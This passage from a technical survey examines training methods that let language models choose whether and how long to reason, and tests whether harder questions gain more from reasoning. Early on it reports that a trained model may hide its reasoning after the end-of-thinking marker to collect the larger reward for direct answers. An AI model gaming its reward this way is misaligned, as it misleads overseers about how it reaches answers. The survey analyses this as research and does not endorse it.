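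After the third stage, the 1.5B model averaged 51.7 percent accuracy and 5,108 tokens on the five benchmarks, compared with 48.6 percent and 10,633 tokens before training. Leaving out the second stage lowered accuracy to 47.6 percent. The 7B model gained 0.4 points and used 41 percent fewer tokens. DeepScaleR-Preview, a 1.5B model already trained extensively with reinforcement learning, lost a point.

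The choice of mode mattered very little. When Tu and colleagues forced the trained 1.5B model to skip thinking on every question, it still scored 50.9 percent, with 4,722 tokens. Its supposedly direct answers on AIME averaged 8,668 tokens. They acknowledge that the model may be moving its reasoning to after the end-of-thinking marker, where it counts as a direct answer and earns the larger reward.

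### Rewards that contain a difficulty estimate

AutoThink's dependence on difficulty follows from its four numbers. Other methods put an estimate of difficulty into the reward explicitly. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, use the reference model's success rate p_ref for this, along with n_ref, the average number of tokens it spent on the question. Apart from small constants, an answer of n tokens earns

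R·(1 + b·δ) − 0.9·p_ref,

where b is 1 for a direct answer and exp(−0.9·p_ref·n/n_ref) for a reasoned one. Only right answers receive the bonus. After a chain of average length, a right answer keeps 41 percent of it on a question the reference model always solves, and 91 percent on one it solves a tenth of the time.

Difficulty here reduces the penalty for using tokens, but the two modes are still compared. A direct answer earns more when p_N(1 + δ) > p_T(1 + b·δ), with b averaged over the right reasoned answers. On a very hard question b is close to 1, so a direct answer earns more roughly when it is right more often than a reasoned one. If neither mode ever succeeds, the two earn the same.

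On AIME 2024, When2Think raised the 1.5B model's pass@3 from 46.0 to 56.0 percent while using 28 percent fewer tokens, compared with scores of 44.7 percent for AdaptThink and 46.7 percent for Thinkless. But When2Think's policy used think mode on every AIME problem, so the improvement can't have come from choosing between modes. A version trained only in think mode did about as well, at 57.3 percent.

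Letting the model choose whether to think did save tokens on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school math problems. The full method used 1,052 tokens per question and had a pass@3 of 85.7 percent, while the think-only version used 1,652 tokens and had a pass@3 of 86.8 percent. These results support Shim and colleagues' decision to treat whether to think and how long to think as separate choices.

CODA controls only the length. Its rule for when to stop compares marginal gain with cost, and measuring that gain would require success rates at several lengths. In training, Wu and colleagues therefore substitute the success rate s of the 16 answers GRPO samples anyway. Two gates turn s into weights:

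w_easy = max(0, (s − 0.75)/0.25)  w_hard = max(0, (0.25 − s)/0.25).

A right answer earns

1 + 0.2·(w_hard − w_easy)·ℓ,

where ℓ runs from 0 to 1 and is larger for answers that are long compared with the rest of the group. A wrong answer earns nothing. If all 16 answers are right, w_easy is 1 and the longest lose up to a fifth of their reward. If two are right, s is 0.125, w_hard is 0.5, and a long right answer can earn up to a tenth extra. Between success rates of 0.25 and 0.75, length has no effect.

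A success rate measures accuracy at one answer length, while the marginal gain is how much accuracy changes as the answer gets longer. Substituting the success rate for the marginal gain works best when the rate is near 100%, because more tokens can then add little accuracy. Even then, the rate doesn't show how much accuracy the model would lose by stopping earlier. CODA limits the risk of losing accuracy this way by keeping the penalty small and giving wrong answers no reward.

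Using a question's success rate to judge how much it would gain from longer reasoning is sound only if questions with low success rates usually improve with length, which is the difficulty assumption again. A low rate can also come from a fact the model lacks or a repeated misreading. Giving the length bonus only to right answers protects against the worst case, because a question with no right answers produces no reward for length. However, if a hard question has one short and one long right answer, the long one earns more even when its length had nothing to do with its success. Comparing success rates at two token limits would show more directly how much accuracy improves with length.

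To test whether restricting the length bonus to correct answers matters, Wu and colleagues gave it to wrong answers too. Answers became much longer, but performance on AIME 2025 did not improve.

With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, CODA averaged 65.6 percent over eight benchmarks, compared with 65.5 percent for plain GRPO, and used 16 percent fewer tokens. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, length fell from 812 to 203 tokens with no loss of accuracy. On AIME 2024, length and accuracy stayed about the same. Removing the bonus for hard questions cut AIME answers from 8,023 to 6,548 tokens and accuracy from 29.6 to 27.5 percent, a difference of five right answers in 240. The evidence for shortening answers to easy questions is therefore much stronger than the evidence for lengthening answers to hard ones.

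### Protecting right answers that are long

Rewards for brevity can also lead GRPO to penalize correct long answers, a problem that *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) addresses. For example, if a correct short answer earns 1 and a correct long answer earns 0.8, a group of six correct short answers and two correct long ones has a mean reward of 0.95. The long answers fall below that mean, so they get negative advantages and training makes every token in them less likely. Over time the model can lose the ability to reason well on the questions that need it.

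To fix this, they calculate GRPO's scores from plain right/wrong rewards, then add a small δ only to correct short answers. In the example, the short answers score δ and the long ones score zero. The short mode still becomes more likely, because raising the probability of one first token lowers that of the other, but training no longer penalizes the contents of a correct chain. If no answer in the group is correct, every score is zero.

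Xu and colleagues also reduce the length effect that led Thinkless to separate its losses. They weight an answer of length L in proportion to L^(−β). At β = 1, short answers dominate much as in GRPO, and at β = 0 all answers count equally. Their best setting was β = 0.4. At that setting, the first token of a 10,000-token answer has about 30 percent of the weight it has in a 500-token answer, compared with 5 percent at β = 1. They also multiply the first token's weight by 10. Without this boost, the thinking rate hardly changed during training, and with a much larger one, the policy sent questions to think mode too early, as in Thinkless.

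For a fairer comparison, Xu and colleagues retrained AdaptThink and Thinkless from the same starting model. These are the results for the 7B version, with changes averaged over MATH-500 and two years of AIME:

| Method | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in tokens (%) | Thinking rate, MATH-500 (%) | Thinking rate, AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptThink | 0.0 | −39.9 | 22.2 | 87.9 |
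| Thinkless | −0.5 | −41.6 | 21.4 | 86.2 |
| Advantage shaping | +3.6 | −43.9 | 22.4 | 87.5 |

The thinking rates are almost identical. The new method could be better at selecting which questions to think about, but most of the extra accuracy seems more likely to come from better answers within each mode, which protecting correct chains should produce.

### Training only the first token

All of these methods train the whole answer, although choosing the mode takes only a single token. In *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) train just that token. The model first learns to signal its mode by writing either one or two line breaks after the marker that opens the reasoning section. It then answers each training question eight times in each mode. A program checks the answers, and the update changes only the probability of the line breaks.

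This saves a great deal of memory, because training no longer has to store intermediate results for every token of a long chain. For a 7B model, Kim and colleagues estimate a peak of 155 gigabytes instead of 436. They also put the total computation at about 2 percent of AdaptThink's, largely because they use about 1,000 questions instead of 40,000. By their accounting, skipping the backward pass over the answer removes two thirds of the work per answer.

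Kim and colleagues call the difference between the model's success rates in think and no-think modes a "difficulty proxy", and treat questions as harder when thinking is more reliable than not thinking. This difference is the gain from thinking. They also drop questions that the model solves less than a quarter of the time in think mode, so the policy gets little training on when to give up.

The scoring method weakens the link between a mode's score and the gain from thinking. It standardizes each mode's count of right answers on a question against that mode's counts on the other questions in the batch. Suppose no-think mode averages two right answers out of eight and think mode averages six, both with a standard deviation of two. A question with four right no-think answers and six right think answers then scores +1 for no-think mode and 0 for think mode. The update favors a direct answer,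 even though thinking would raise the success rate from 50 to 75 percent. Standardizing also cancels almost all of the small extra reward that Kim and colleagues give to direct answers, because multiplying every count in a mode by the same number doesn't change its standardized scores.

The training takes little compute, but the results are modest. On MATH-500 and AIME 2024, DeepSeek's 1.5B model averaged 51.3 percent with this training, compared with 56.5 for AdaptThink and 54.6 for Thinkless. Part of that gap is expected, because the training can't improve the answers themselves. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy over MATH-500 and two years of AIME fell from 78.6 percent in think mode to 62.0 percent after training, while it used 23 percent fewer tokens. Choosing randomly between the original model's two modes would score about 67 percent with the same number of tokens.

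Results varied outside mathematics. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GPQA fell from 58.8 percent to 31.1 after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to signal its mode. It recovered to 55.4 after the second stage, with thinking used on 67 percent of questions. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, accuracy fell from 49.5 percent to 30.2 and recovered only to 35.4. Kim and colleagues also found that the probability of the no-think line breaks was weakly related to accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B, and that the relation differed between benchmarks.

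## Do harder questions gain more? The argument and its tests

The difficulty assumption sounds obvious, and part of it is. The full argument has four steps:

1. Easy questions gain little from reasoning, because the model already gets them right.
2. Harder questions gain more.
3. The gain keeps rising all the way to the hardest questions.
4. A pattern that holds between groups of questions, such as the levels of a benchmark, also holds for single questions.

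Only the first step follows from the ceiling on gain. The other three are claims about how models behave, and a selector based on difficulty relies on all three. If the gain drops among the hardest questions, a rule that sends those to think mode first will waste tokens. If the pattern holds only between groups, it can help a developer set one budget for a whole benchmark but not choose between two questions.

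### Gains across levels and benchmarks

Before building AdaptThink, Zhang and colleagues compared thinking and no-think modes on the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. They had DeepSeek's 7B model answer each problem 16 times in each mode, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens. The modes scored about the same on Levels 1 to 3, with no-think mode slightly ahead on Level 1. Thinking helped notably only on harder problems. The levels come with the dataset and don't depend on the model's answers, so the bias from shared samples can't explain the trend.

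The gain also rises from one benchmark to the next. These are the scores of the two models before AdaptThink training:

| Model | Benchmark | No-think (%) | Think (%) | Gain (points) | Gain as a share of no-think errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 69.8 | 79.0 | +9.2 | 30% |
| 1.5B | MATH-500 | 67.2 | 80.6 | +13.4 | 41% |
| 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 14.0 | 29.4 | +15.4 | 18% |
| 7B | GSM8K | 85.1 | 87.9 | +2.8 | 19% |
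| 7B | MATH-500 | 80.6 | 90.2 | +9.6 | 49% |
| 7B | AIME 2024 | 24.2 | 53.5 | +29.3 | 39% |

The last column is less consistent. For the 1.5B model, the no-think error rate rises from 33 percent on MATH-500 to 86 percent on AIME, but the gain from thinking grows by only two points, so thinking fixes a smaller share of the errors on AIME.

The best length for a chain of thought also grows with problem difficulty. On MATH-500, *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) puts the best budget at about 1,000 tokens for Level 1 problems and 7,500 for Level 5. This supports giving harder problems longer chains if they get any chain at all. It doesn't show that they gain more from reasoning, because even a small improvement can take many tokens.

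Trained policies use think mode more often at higher difficulty levels too. Shim and colleagues' policy, When2Think, uses it on about 20 percent of attempts at Level 1 and over 70 percent at Level 5. But the reward used in training already includes a difficulty estimate, so this is hardly independent evidence that harder problems gain more from reasoning.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) point out another weakness of comparisons between benchmarks. They compared thinking and non-thinking models at equal token budgets and found little difference on MATH-500, a gap on AIME 2024 and a wider gap on AIME 2025. Yet people scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one. One possible explanation is that the models had seen more of the older problems in training. A model that remembers an answer doesn't need to work it out, so thinking may appear to help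 more on "harder" benchmarks partly because they are newer.

### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested the role of the chain by tampering with it. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue from there. A wrong final answer meant that the error had carried through.

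| Questions | Accuracy of Gemma-2-9B (%) | Errors that carried through (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 40.9 |

BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The comparison isn't quite fair because Jia and Mu changed numbers and operators on GSM8K but inserted false statements on the other two, so they also ran the missing combinations. False statements on GSM8K carried through only 6.5 percent of the time, while changed numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's arithmetic problems carried through 64.5 percent of the time. The task matters more than the type of error. The pattern also appeared with Llama-3.1-8B, but the differences between tasks were much smaller with DeepSeek's 7B reasoning model, which followed planted errors less often.

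This is good evidence that the chain contributes little on easy questions, where the model reaches the right answer whatever the chain contains. It is weaker evidence that harder questions gain more, because a model can depend on a chain without benefiting from it. Among the MMLU subjects, planted errors carried through to the answer least often in high-school psychology (7.5 percent) and most often in "global facts" (53.7 percent), which asks for statistics about the world. Reasoning can't do much to supply a statistic the model doesn't know, and the model may follow the planted error there because it has no firm answer of its own. The test also excludes every question the model got wrong at first, so it can't show whether reasoning helps on the hardest questions.

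### The hardest questions

Doubts about whether the hardest questions gain the most from extra computation are older than reasoning models. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) had Google's PaLM 2 answer 500 MATH problems 2,048 times each and sorted the problems into five equal groups by success rate. These groups predicted the value of extra computation better than the dataset's own difficulty levels did.

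The extra computation was spent searching over many solutions, using a second model to score them. In the simpler method, best-of-N, the model writes N solutions and the scores are used to choose between them. In beam search, the second model scores partial solutions, and the first continues only the best ones. The budget ranged from 4 to 256 solutions. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as the budget grew, apparently because it found solutions that the second model scored too highly. On the third and fourth groups, it consistently beat best-of-N. On the hardest group, no method made much progress.

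He, Wen and colleagues cite this work as an example of allocating computation by difficulty. Its results support using difficulty to choose a method, but the hardest fifth of the problems gained almost nothing. Snell, Lee and colleagues had chosen mathematics because they expected extra computation to help most when a model already has the knowledge a question needs. They also left the 2,048 answers per problem out of their comparison of computation, so their difficulty groups were a research tool that would take too much computation for a selector to use.

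Puzzles let researchers test a wide range of difficulty, because the same puzzle gets harder as it gets bigger. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues used four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which transferring n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves (31 for five disks and 255 for eight). They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart V3. The non-thinking models did at least as well on small puzzles. The thinking models did better on medium ones and failed only at larger sizes, but every model scored zero on the largest puzzles. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the thinking models also began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their token limits.

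These models are from early 2025, and current ones would presumably fail at larger puzzle sizes. The shape of the curve is less likely to change, because it follows from the two ceilings on gain. If the puzzles range from ones the model always solves without thinking to ones it never solves even with thinking, the gain is zero at both ends and any benefit must lie in between. A test with a narrower range of difficulty can show only the rise or only the fall. MATH-500 mostly shows the rise, since DeepSeek's 7B model solves 90 percent of it in think mode and few of the problems are beyond its reach.

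The gain from reasoning can even turn negative on hard questions. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) covers theory-of-mind tasks, in which a model must track what the characters in a story believe. Slow thinking hurt performance on these tasks when complexity was high. On simpler benchmarks of the same kind, extra reasoning effort made no significant difference.

### Software repair

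He, Wen and colleagues found the most striking result against the difficulty assumption. Using published results, they ranked 16 systems by how many of the 300 repair tasks in SWE-bench Lite each had solved. They defined a task's gain as the success rate of the top four systems minus that of the bottom four, and its difficulty as the failure rate across all 16. The correlation between difficulty and gain was −0.78, or −0.49 without the 76 tasks that no system solved.

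The definition of difficulty pushes both figures down because it includes the failures of the top four systems. Failures by the bottom four could offset this, but those systems solve so few tasks that they have little influence. In one of the selection results, giving the hardest quarter of the tasks to the top systems and the rest to the bottom ones solved 5.4 percent overall. No system solves any task in that hardest quarter, so the bottom four's average success rate across all tasks is also 5.4 percent. The gain therefore depends almost entirely on the top four's success rate, and the −0.78 largely reflects that tasks count as hard when the strong systems fail them.

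Measuring difficulty on the bottom four alone would avoid this problem, but it would leave most tasks tied at the highest difficulty. The four have an average success rate of 5.4 percent, so at least 78 percent of the tasks must be ones that all four fail.

The result still counts against a rule that gives the hardest tasks the most computation. Upgrading a random quarter of the tasks solved 18.0 percent overall, more than three times as many as upgrading the hardest quarter. A practical selector's results would be less extreme in either direction, because it has to guess difficulty from the description of the fault. Two language models' guesses correlated with gain at −0.09 and +0.06, and choosing tasks by guessed difficulty solved 18.1 percent, about the same as chance.

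The −0.78 figure also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning length, because the top and bottom systems are built on different models. He, Wen and colleagues varied the thinking budget of a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 80 tasks. At five increasing budgets from 1,024 to 16,000 tokens, the success rate was 10.0, 6.4, 10.0, 15.0 and 10.0 percent, which shows no trend. But more attempts did help. On a larger sample, the share of tasks solved at least once rose from 14.2 percent with one attempt to 37.0 percent with eight.

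He, Wen and colleagues repeated the correlation on four other sets of tasks:

| Tasks | Correlation of difficulty with gain |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, 300 tasks | −0.78 |
| The same without the 76 never-solved tasks | −0.49 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 140 database tasks | −0.38 |
| FinQA, 150 questions on financial reports | +0.01 |
| BIRD, 150 questions to turn into database queries | +0.06 |
| MATH, 150 problems | +0.26 |

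The FinQA figure means little because the stronger models barely improved on the weaker one there, leaving almost no gain for difficulty to predict. On MATH, accuracy rose from 65.3 to 82.3 percent, and choosing the hardest problems worked well. But difficulty on MATH is the level given in the dataset, which doesn't depend on any system's failures. The contrast between −0.78 and +0.26 therefore reflects both a real difference between the tasks and a different definition of difficulty, and we can't tell how much each contributes.

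### From levels to single problems

Even on MATH, the dataset most favorable to the assumption that harder questions gain more from reasoning, a problem's difficulty level poorly predicts how much that problem gains. The correlation between level and gain is 0.26, so level accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in gain between problems (0.26² ≈ 0.07). Some of the remaining variation is sampling noise.

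The AdaptThink pilot also shows this. On Levels 1 to 4, thinking raised the success rate on fewer than half of the problems. The average gain can still rise with difficulty. Suppose thinking adds an average of 5 points at one level and 15 at the next, where a quarter of the problems gain 60 points each and the rest gain nothing. A selector that uses only the level must turn thinking on for all the problems at the second level or for none. Turning it on for all of them wastes three quarters of the extra tokens.

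### Chain length and accuracy

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, dispute one version of the assumption, that the best reasoning length keeps growing with difficulty. Their evidence comes from observing unmodified models and from training models.

For the first, they sampled 64 answers from three Qwen3 models to each question in GSM8K and MATH-500. They converted each answer's length L into

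z = (L − mean length of the right answers to that question) / (standard deviation of those lengths),

so that z is 0 for an answer of typical length and +2 for an unusually long one. They then plotted accuracy against z for three groups of questions. On questions with a success rate above 75 percent, accuracy was high at almost any length. On questions with a rate of 25 percent or less, it was low at any length. Only in the band between 25 and 75 percent did length make a clear difference. Accuracy there peaked at or slightly below the typical length and fell off on both sides. Three models from other families gave broadly similar curves, though less clearly.

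This is a correlation, and part of it follows from arithmetic. Suppose answers of some unusual length are twice as common among wrong answers as among right ones. On a question with a 50 percent success rate, accuracy at that length drops to 33 percent. With the same two-to-one ratio, accuracy drops from 95 to about 90 percent on an easy question and from 5 to 3 percent on a hard one. Length can therefore be equally informative about every question and still appear to matter only on questions of middling difficulty. The peak is also near zero partly because the measure of length is centered on the right answers.

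Nor do the curves reveal what would happen if the model reasoned for longer. A model that gets lost writes a long chain and then a wrong answer, and in that case the length is a symptom of the failure. He, Zhou and colleagues also left out questions with fewer than three right answers, which on MATH-500 removed as many questions as each model never solved. The flat curve for hard questions thus describes the rarely solved ones, and there are not many of them:

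| Model | Never solved | Solved up to 25% of the time | 25–75% | Over 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25 | 43 | 36 | 396 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26 | 38 | 20 | 416 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21 | 31 | 23 | 425 |

Only 4 to 7 percent of MATH-500 questions fall in the sensitive middle band. If length matters mainly there, a selector that chooses the right length would change the score on very few questions, though it could still save many tokens on the rest.

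In the training part, He, Zhou and colleagues changed the length deliberately. They trained each model on MATH with one of two rewards:

short: r = y − L/L_max  long: r = y + L/L_max,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and L_max is the longest chain allowed. They then grouped questions by the original model's success rate and looked at how length and accuracy had changed on each. The short reward cut length in every group. Accuracy hardly changed on the hardest questions and slipped a little on the easiest, but it rose on many questions in the middle, especially those with an original success rate between 25 and 50 percent. The long reward made chains longer, and accuracy in the middle went up on some questions and down on others. On the hardest questions it stayed about where it was.

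That is stronger evidence than the curves, because the researchers set the incentive themselves. But it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because both rewards include y and so also trained the models in mathematics. When He, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with y alone, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 90.2 to 91.5 percent while its answers shrank from about 4,800 tokens to 3,000. Some of the improvement under the short reward might therefore have come without any reward for brevity. Comparing the short reward with y alone on the same groups of questions would settle this, but they don't report that comparison.

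The long reward is a poor test of whether hard questions need more reasoning, because much of the text it added was repetition rather than reasoning. In later training the chains grew until they reached the 6,144-token limit, and only 35 to 40 percent of responses from the 1.7B and 8B models reached a final answer.

Neither part addresses the choice between thinking and no-thinking modes, either. He, Zhou and colleagues measure difficulty from long reasoned answers, so a question that the model always solves with thinking and never without it counts as easy, even though it has the largest possible gain from thinking. Their results apply to how long a chain of reasoning should be once the model has started one.

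### Too little computation or too little ability

A larger token budget helps a model that ran out of tokens, but not one that can't solve the question at all. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) separated these two kinds of failure by restarting two small models, Ministral-3 3B and Gemma-4 E4B, from scratch with budgets of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. Both models ran in thinking mode, with four attempts at each budget. Bulut chose MATH problems of intermediate difficulty and, for this comparison, excluded those a model could solve almost at once, which left 42 for Ministral and 40 for Gemma.

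| Token budget | Solved by Ministral-3 | Solved by Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0% | 10–12% |
| 2,048 | 19% | 10–12% |
| 4,096 | 45% | 10–12% |
| 8,192 | 79% | 10–12% |

At 1,024 tokens, nearly all of these problems look hard for both models, and slightly harder for Ministral. A selector based on difficulty at that budget would treat the two models alike, but raising the budget eightfold lets Ministral solve most of its problems and does not help Gemma overall. On 18 of Gemma's 40 problems, the success rate fell at some point as the budget grew, and on five of those it fell by at least 50 percentage points. With four attempts per budget, luck probably explains many of the smaller drops.

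Restarting is also a control for a common way of studying chains of thought. Researchers cut a chain at some point, let the model continue for a fixed number of tokens, and look for the point from which it starts to succeed. The model may succeed from there only because the remaining work now fits the budget, not because the chain has reached a breakthrough. Bulut therefore compared each continuation with a fresh start that used the same total number of tokens. Among 178 combinations of model and problem, only one met his criterion for a chain whose value a fresh start couldn't match. Continuing beat restarting in all nine cases he checked where the budgets matched exactly, so the partial chains saved tokens, but they very rarely made a problem solvable that a larger budget would not have.

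The label "too little ability" depends on the largest budget tested, and 8,192 tokens is short by current standards. Gemma might solve some of the problems given that label with 60,000. The experiment also used only two small models, compressed to run on a local machine, and one family of problems. Still, the type of failure depends on both the model and the question, since the two models fell into the same category on only 42 of the 89 problems. Measuring the full restart curve takes up to 61,000 tokens per problem. A developer can use it to find out which kind of failure is typical of a model and a workload, but it takes far too many tokens to run on each question.

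### "Hard but solvable"

A defender of the difficulty assumption can reply that "hard" always meant "hard but solvable", so a test full of problems that no system can solve doesn't test the assumption.

This is a fair reading of many of the papers, and it rescues more than one might expect. Suppose thinking solves every question in a set with probability at least s. The gain D and the no-think difficulty d_N must then satisfy

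d_N − (1 − s) ≤ D ≤ d_N.

If s is 0.9, the gain is always within 0.1 of the no-think difficulty, so a harder question must gain more than an easier one whenever their difficulties differ by more than 0.1. If s is 1, the gain equals the difficulty. This version of the assumption follows from the definitions and needs no experiment to establish it.

But the guarantee weakens quickly as the definition of "solvable" loosens. If "solvable" means that thinking succeeds at least 30 percent of the time, the guarantee covers only pairs of questions whose difficulties differ by more than 0.7. The guarantee also fails if difficulty is measured from think-mode answers or from an average that includes the strongest systems. On SWE-bench Lite, the correlation was still −0.49 after excluding unsolved tasks.

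The main drawback of the reply is that a selector now needs some information about a question's success rate in think mode to tell whether the question is solvable. He, Wen and colleagues could remove the 76 hopeless tasks because they had the results of all 16 systems, but a selector has to choose before it has any results.

How much this matters depends on the questions and the token budget. Qwen3-8B never solved 21 of the 500 problems in MATH-500, about 4 percent, so a selector that treats every question there as solvable will seldom be wrong. On SWE-bench Lite, 25 percent of the problems went unsolved even with 16 systems trying, and a rule that picked the hardest quarter picked only those problems. A selector that can give Ministral-3 only 2,048 tokens should treat most of Bulut's problems as unsolvable, but one that can give it 8,192 should send the same problems to think mode.

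## GSM8K, GPQA and the kind of task

Thinking can help a model much more on one set of questions than on another that is equally hard for it. In tests by Ning and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B solved 53.3 percent of AIME 2025 and 53.0 percent of GPQA without thinking. Thinking added 16.7 points on AIME and 1.5 on GPQA. A selector based only on difficulty would have treated the two sets alike.

### Scores without and with thinking

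The table compares those results with results from three other models. Zhang and colleagues measured the two DeepSeek models, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Lock Expert*, measured Qwen3-4B as Alibaba released it. The last column shows how many extra tokens thinking uses for each additional right answer, calculated by dividing the extra tokens per question by the gain in accuracy.

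| Model | Benchmark | No-think (%) | Think (%) | Gain (points) | Extra tokens per extra right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | GSM8K | 69.8 | 79.0 | +9.2 | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 14.0 | 29.4 | +15.4 | 64,000 |
| DeepSeek 7B | GSM8K | 85.1 | 87.9 | +2.8 | 14,000 |
| DeepSeek 7B | MATH-500 | 80.6 | 90.2 | +9.6 | 31,000 |
| DeepSeek 7B | AIME 2024 | 24.2 | 53.5 | +29.3 | 29,000 |
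| DeepSeek 7B | MMLU | 51.2 | 63.4 | +12.2 | 9,000 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 82.2 | 92.0 | +9.8 | 38,000 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 20.7 | 61.7 | +41.0 | 17,000 |
| Qwen3-4B | GPQA | 42.8 | 53.1 | +10.3 | 59,000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | MATH-500 | 86.8 | 85.0 | −1.8 | none gained |
| Qwen3.5-9B | AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 70.0 | +16.7 | 62,000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | GPQA | 53.0 | 54.5 | +1.5 | 850,000 |

In mathematics, the assumption that harder questions gain more from reasoning holds fairly well. Every model gains most from reasoning on AIME, its hardest mathematics benchmark, and reasoning lowers Qwen3.5-9B's score on MATH-500 by only nine problems out of 500.

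The number of tokens needed for each extra right answer doesn't follow the same order. The smaller DeepSeek model needs eight times as many on AIME as on GSM8K, so if tokens are limited, it should use them to think about GSM8K questions first. Qwen3-4B, however, needs the fewest tokens per extra right answer on AIME.

The pattern doesn't hold outside mathematics. DeepSeek's 7B model gains more on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, than on MATH-500. Some of that gain may come from formatting. The 1.5B model scored 20.6 percent on MMLU without thinking, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so many of its direct answers were probably in a form the grading program couldn't read.

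On programming problems, thinking made Qwen3.5-9B worse. Its score fell from 35.9 to 21.6 percent on LiveCodeBench and from 32.8 to 23.5 percent on Codeforces competition problems. In no-think mode, both sets are harder for the model than GPQA. Its reasoning chains averaged 16,000 to 18,000 tokens, and a token limit may have cut many of them off before the program was complete. Thinking also lowered the smaller Qwen3.5-2B's average over five benchmarks from 18.7 to 11.8 percent, with outputs averaging 26,600 tokens.

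### How much GPQA gains

*Path-Lock Expert* also reports a far larger gain on GPQA, from 30 to 66 percent with thinking, but for a modified version of Qwen3-4B, not the one people can download. A gain that large would make GPQA look much like AIME. Wang and colleagues had rebuilt the model to stop reasoning from leaking into its no-think answers. They gave every layer two copies of its feed-forward block, the part that processes each token separately, reserved one copy for each mode, and retrained the model.

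The scores in that comparison are unreliable. The GPQA scores are all even whole numbers, as they would be with 50 questions but not with 198. A rebuilt Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the same data, scored 40 percent without thinking and 6 percent with it. Such a low score on a four-option test suggests that most chains ended without a usable answer. The chains averaged only 1,821 tokens, so a token limit can't be the main cause. A third model, built from the raw version of Qwen3-4B, averaged exactly 16,384 tokens in both modes, so every answer must have reached the limit.

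The gain also depended on the training data. With harder training problems, the rebuilt Qwen3-4B scored 26 percent without thinking and 42 percent with it, a gain of 16 points. Another table in the paper gives 40 and 48 percent on the same benchmark, a gain of 8 points, for what seems to be the same model. The reasoning chains in that table are three times as long.

In the tests by Tan and colleagues, DeepSeek's 7B model also scored below guessing on GPQA without thinking, at 19.2 percent. Part of its 28-point gain with thinking must come from giving more answers that the program could grade.

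The released Qwen3-4B gives better evidence. Wang and colleagues report two measurements of it, with gains of 4.0 and 10.3 points. The difference between them could easily be due to chance. If the two modes disagree on a fifth of GPQA's 198 questions, a gain measured from one answer per mode has a standard error of about 3 points. The 1.5 points for Qwen3.5-9B amount to three questions, which is too few to distinguish from zero.

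Leaked reasoning might explain why these gains are small. Qwen3.5-9B writes 3,100 tokens per GPQA question even in no-think mode, and those could already contain most of the useful reasoning. We can check this with the rebuilt models, whose direct answers are short. One of them, built from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, scored 45.9 percent on GPQA with 736 tokens per answer and 49.5 percent with 15,014. On AIME 2024, the same model went from 44.7 to 61.3 percent. So the gain on GPQA stays small even without leaked reasoning, which is consistent with the four-point gap Liu and colleagues found between their Easy and Normal strategies.

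The multiple-choice format slightly reduces the measured gain. If a model solves a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4, so a rise in k raises the score by three quarters as much. Correcting for this turns a gain of 1.5 points into 2 and one of 10.3 into about 14. It also lowers Qwen3.5-9B's score without thinking from 53.0 percent to 37 percent, so GPQA was the harder of the two sets in the opening comparison, and thinking still raised the score on it far less.

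Cut-off reasoning chains may hide more of the gain from reasoning on GPQA. Qwen3.5-9B scored 63.1 percent when a prompt let it decide how much to reason, and it used fewer tokens than with full thinking, so full thinking was probably missing questions the model could have answered correctly. For models of this size, reasoning seems most likely to add 2 to 10 points on GPQA, compared with 15 to 40 on AIME.

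### Calculation and recall

An AIME problem contains everything needed to solve it apart from general mathematical knowledge. A GPQA question often also requires a specialist fact that algebra can't supply, such as how a particular reagent behaves.

Suppose a question needs one fact, which the model recalls with probability f, and one calculation, which it gets right with probability c_N without thinking and c_T with it. If the two are independent and thinking doesn't affect recall, the gain is

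D = f × (c_T − c_N).

Suppose two questions each require the model to recall a fact and then use it in a calculation, and thinking raises the calculation's success rate from 40 to 90 percent. Thinking raises accuracy by 50 points on a question where the model is sure of the fact, but by only 15 points on one where it recalls the fact 30 percent of the time. The second question gains less even though it is harder.

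In one control experiment, Wang and colleagues rebuilt a model from the raw Qwen3-4B, training it on equal numbers of reasoned and direct answers. Thinking raised its score by 18 points on both MATH-500 and AIME 2024. On GPQA, it scored 34 percent in either mode, although think mode used 46 times as many tokens. That score is not far above guessing, so the model probably lacked much of the chemistry and physics it needed. Wang and colleagues say their method doesn't supply missing scientific knowledge.

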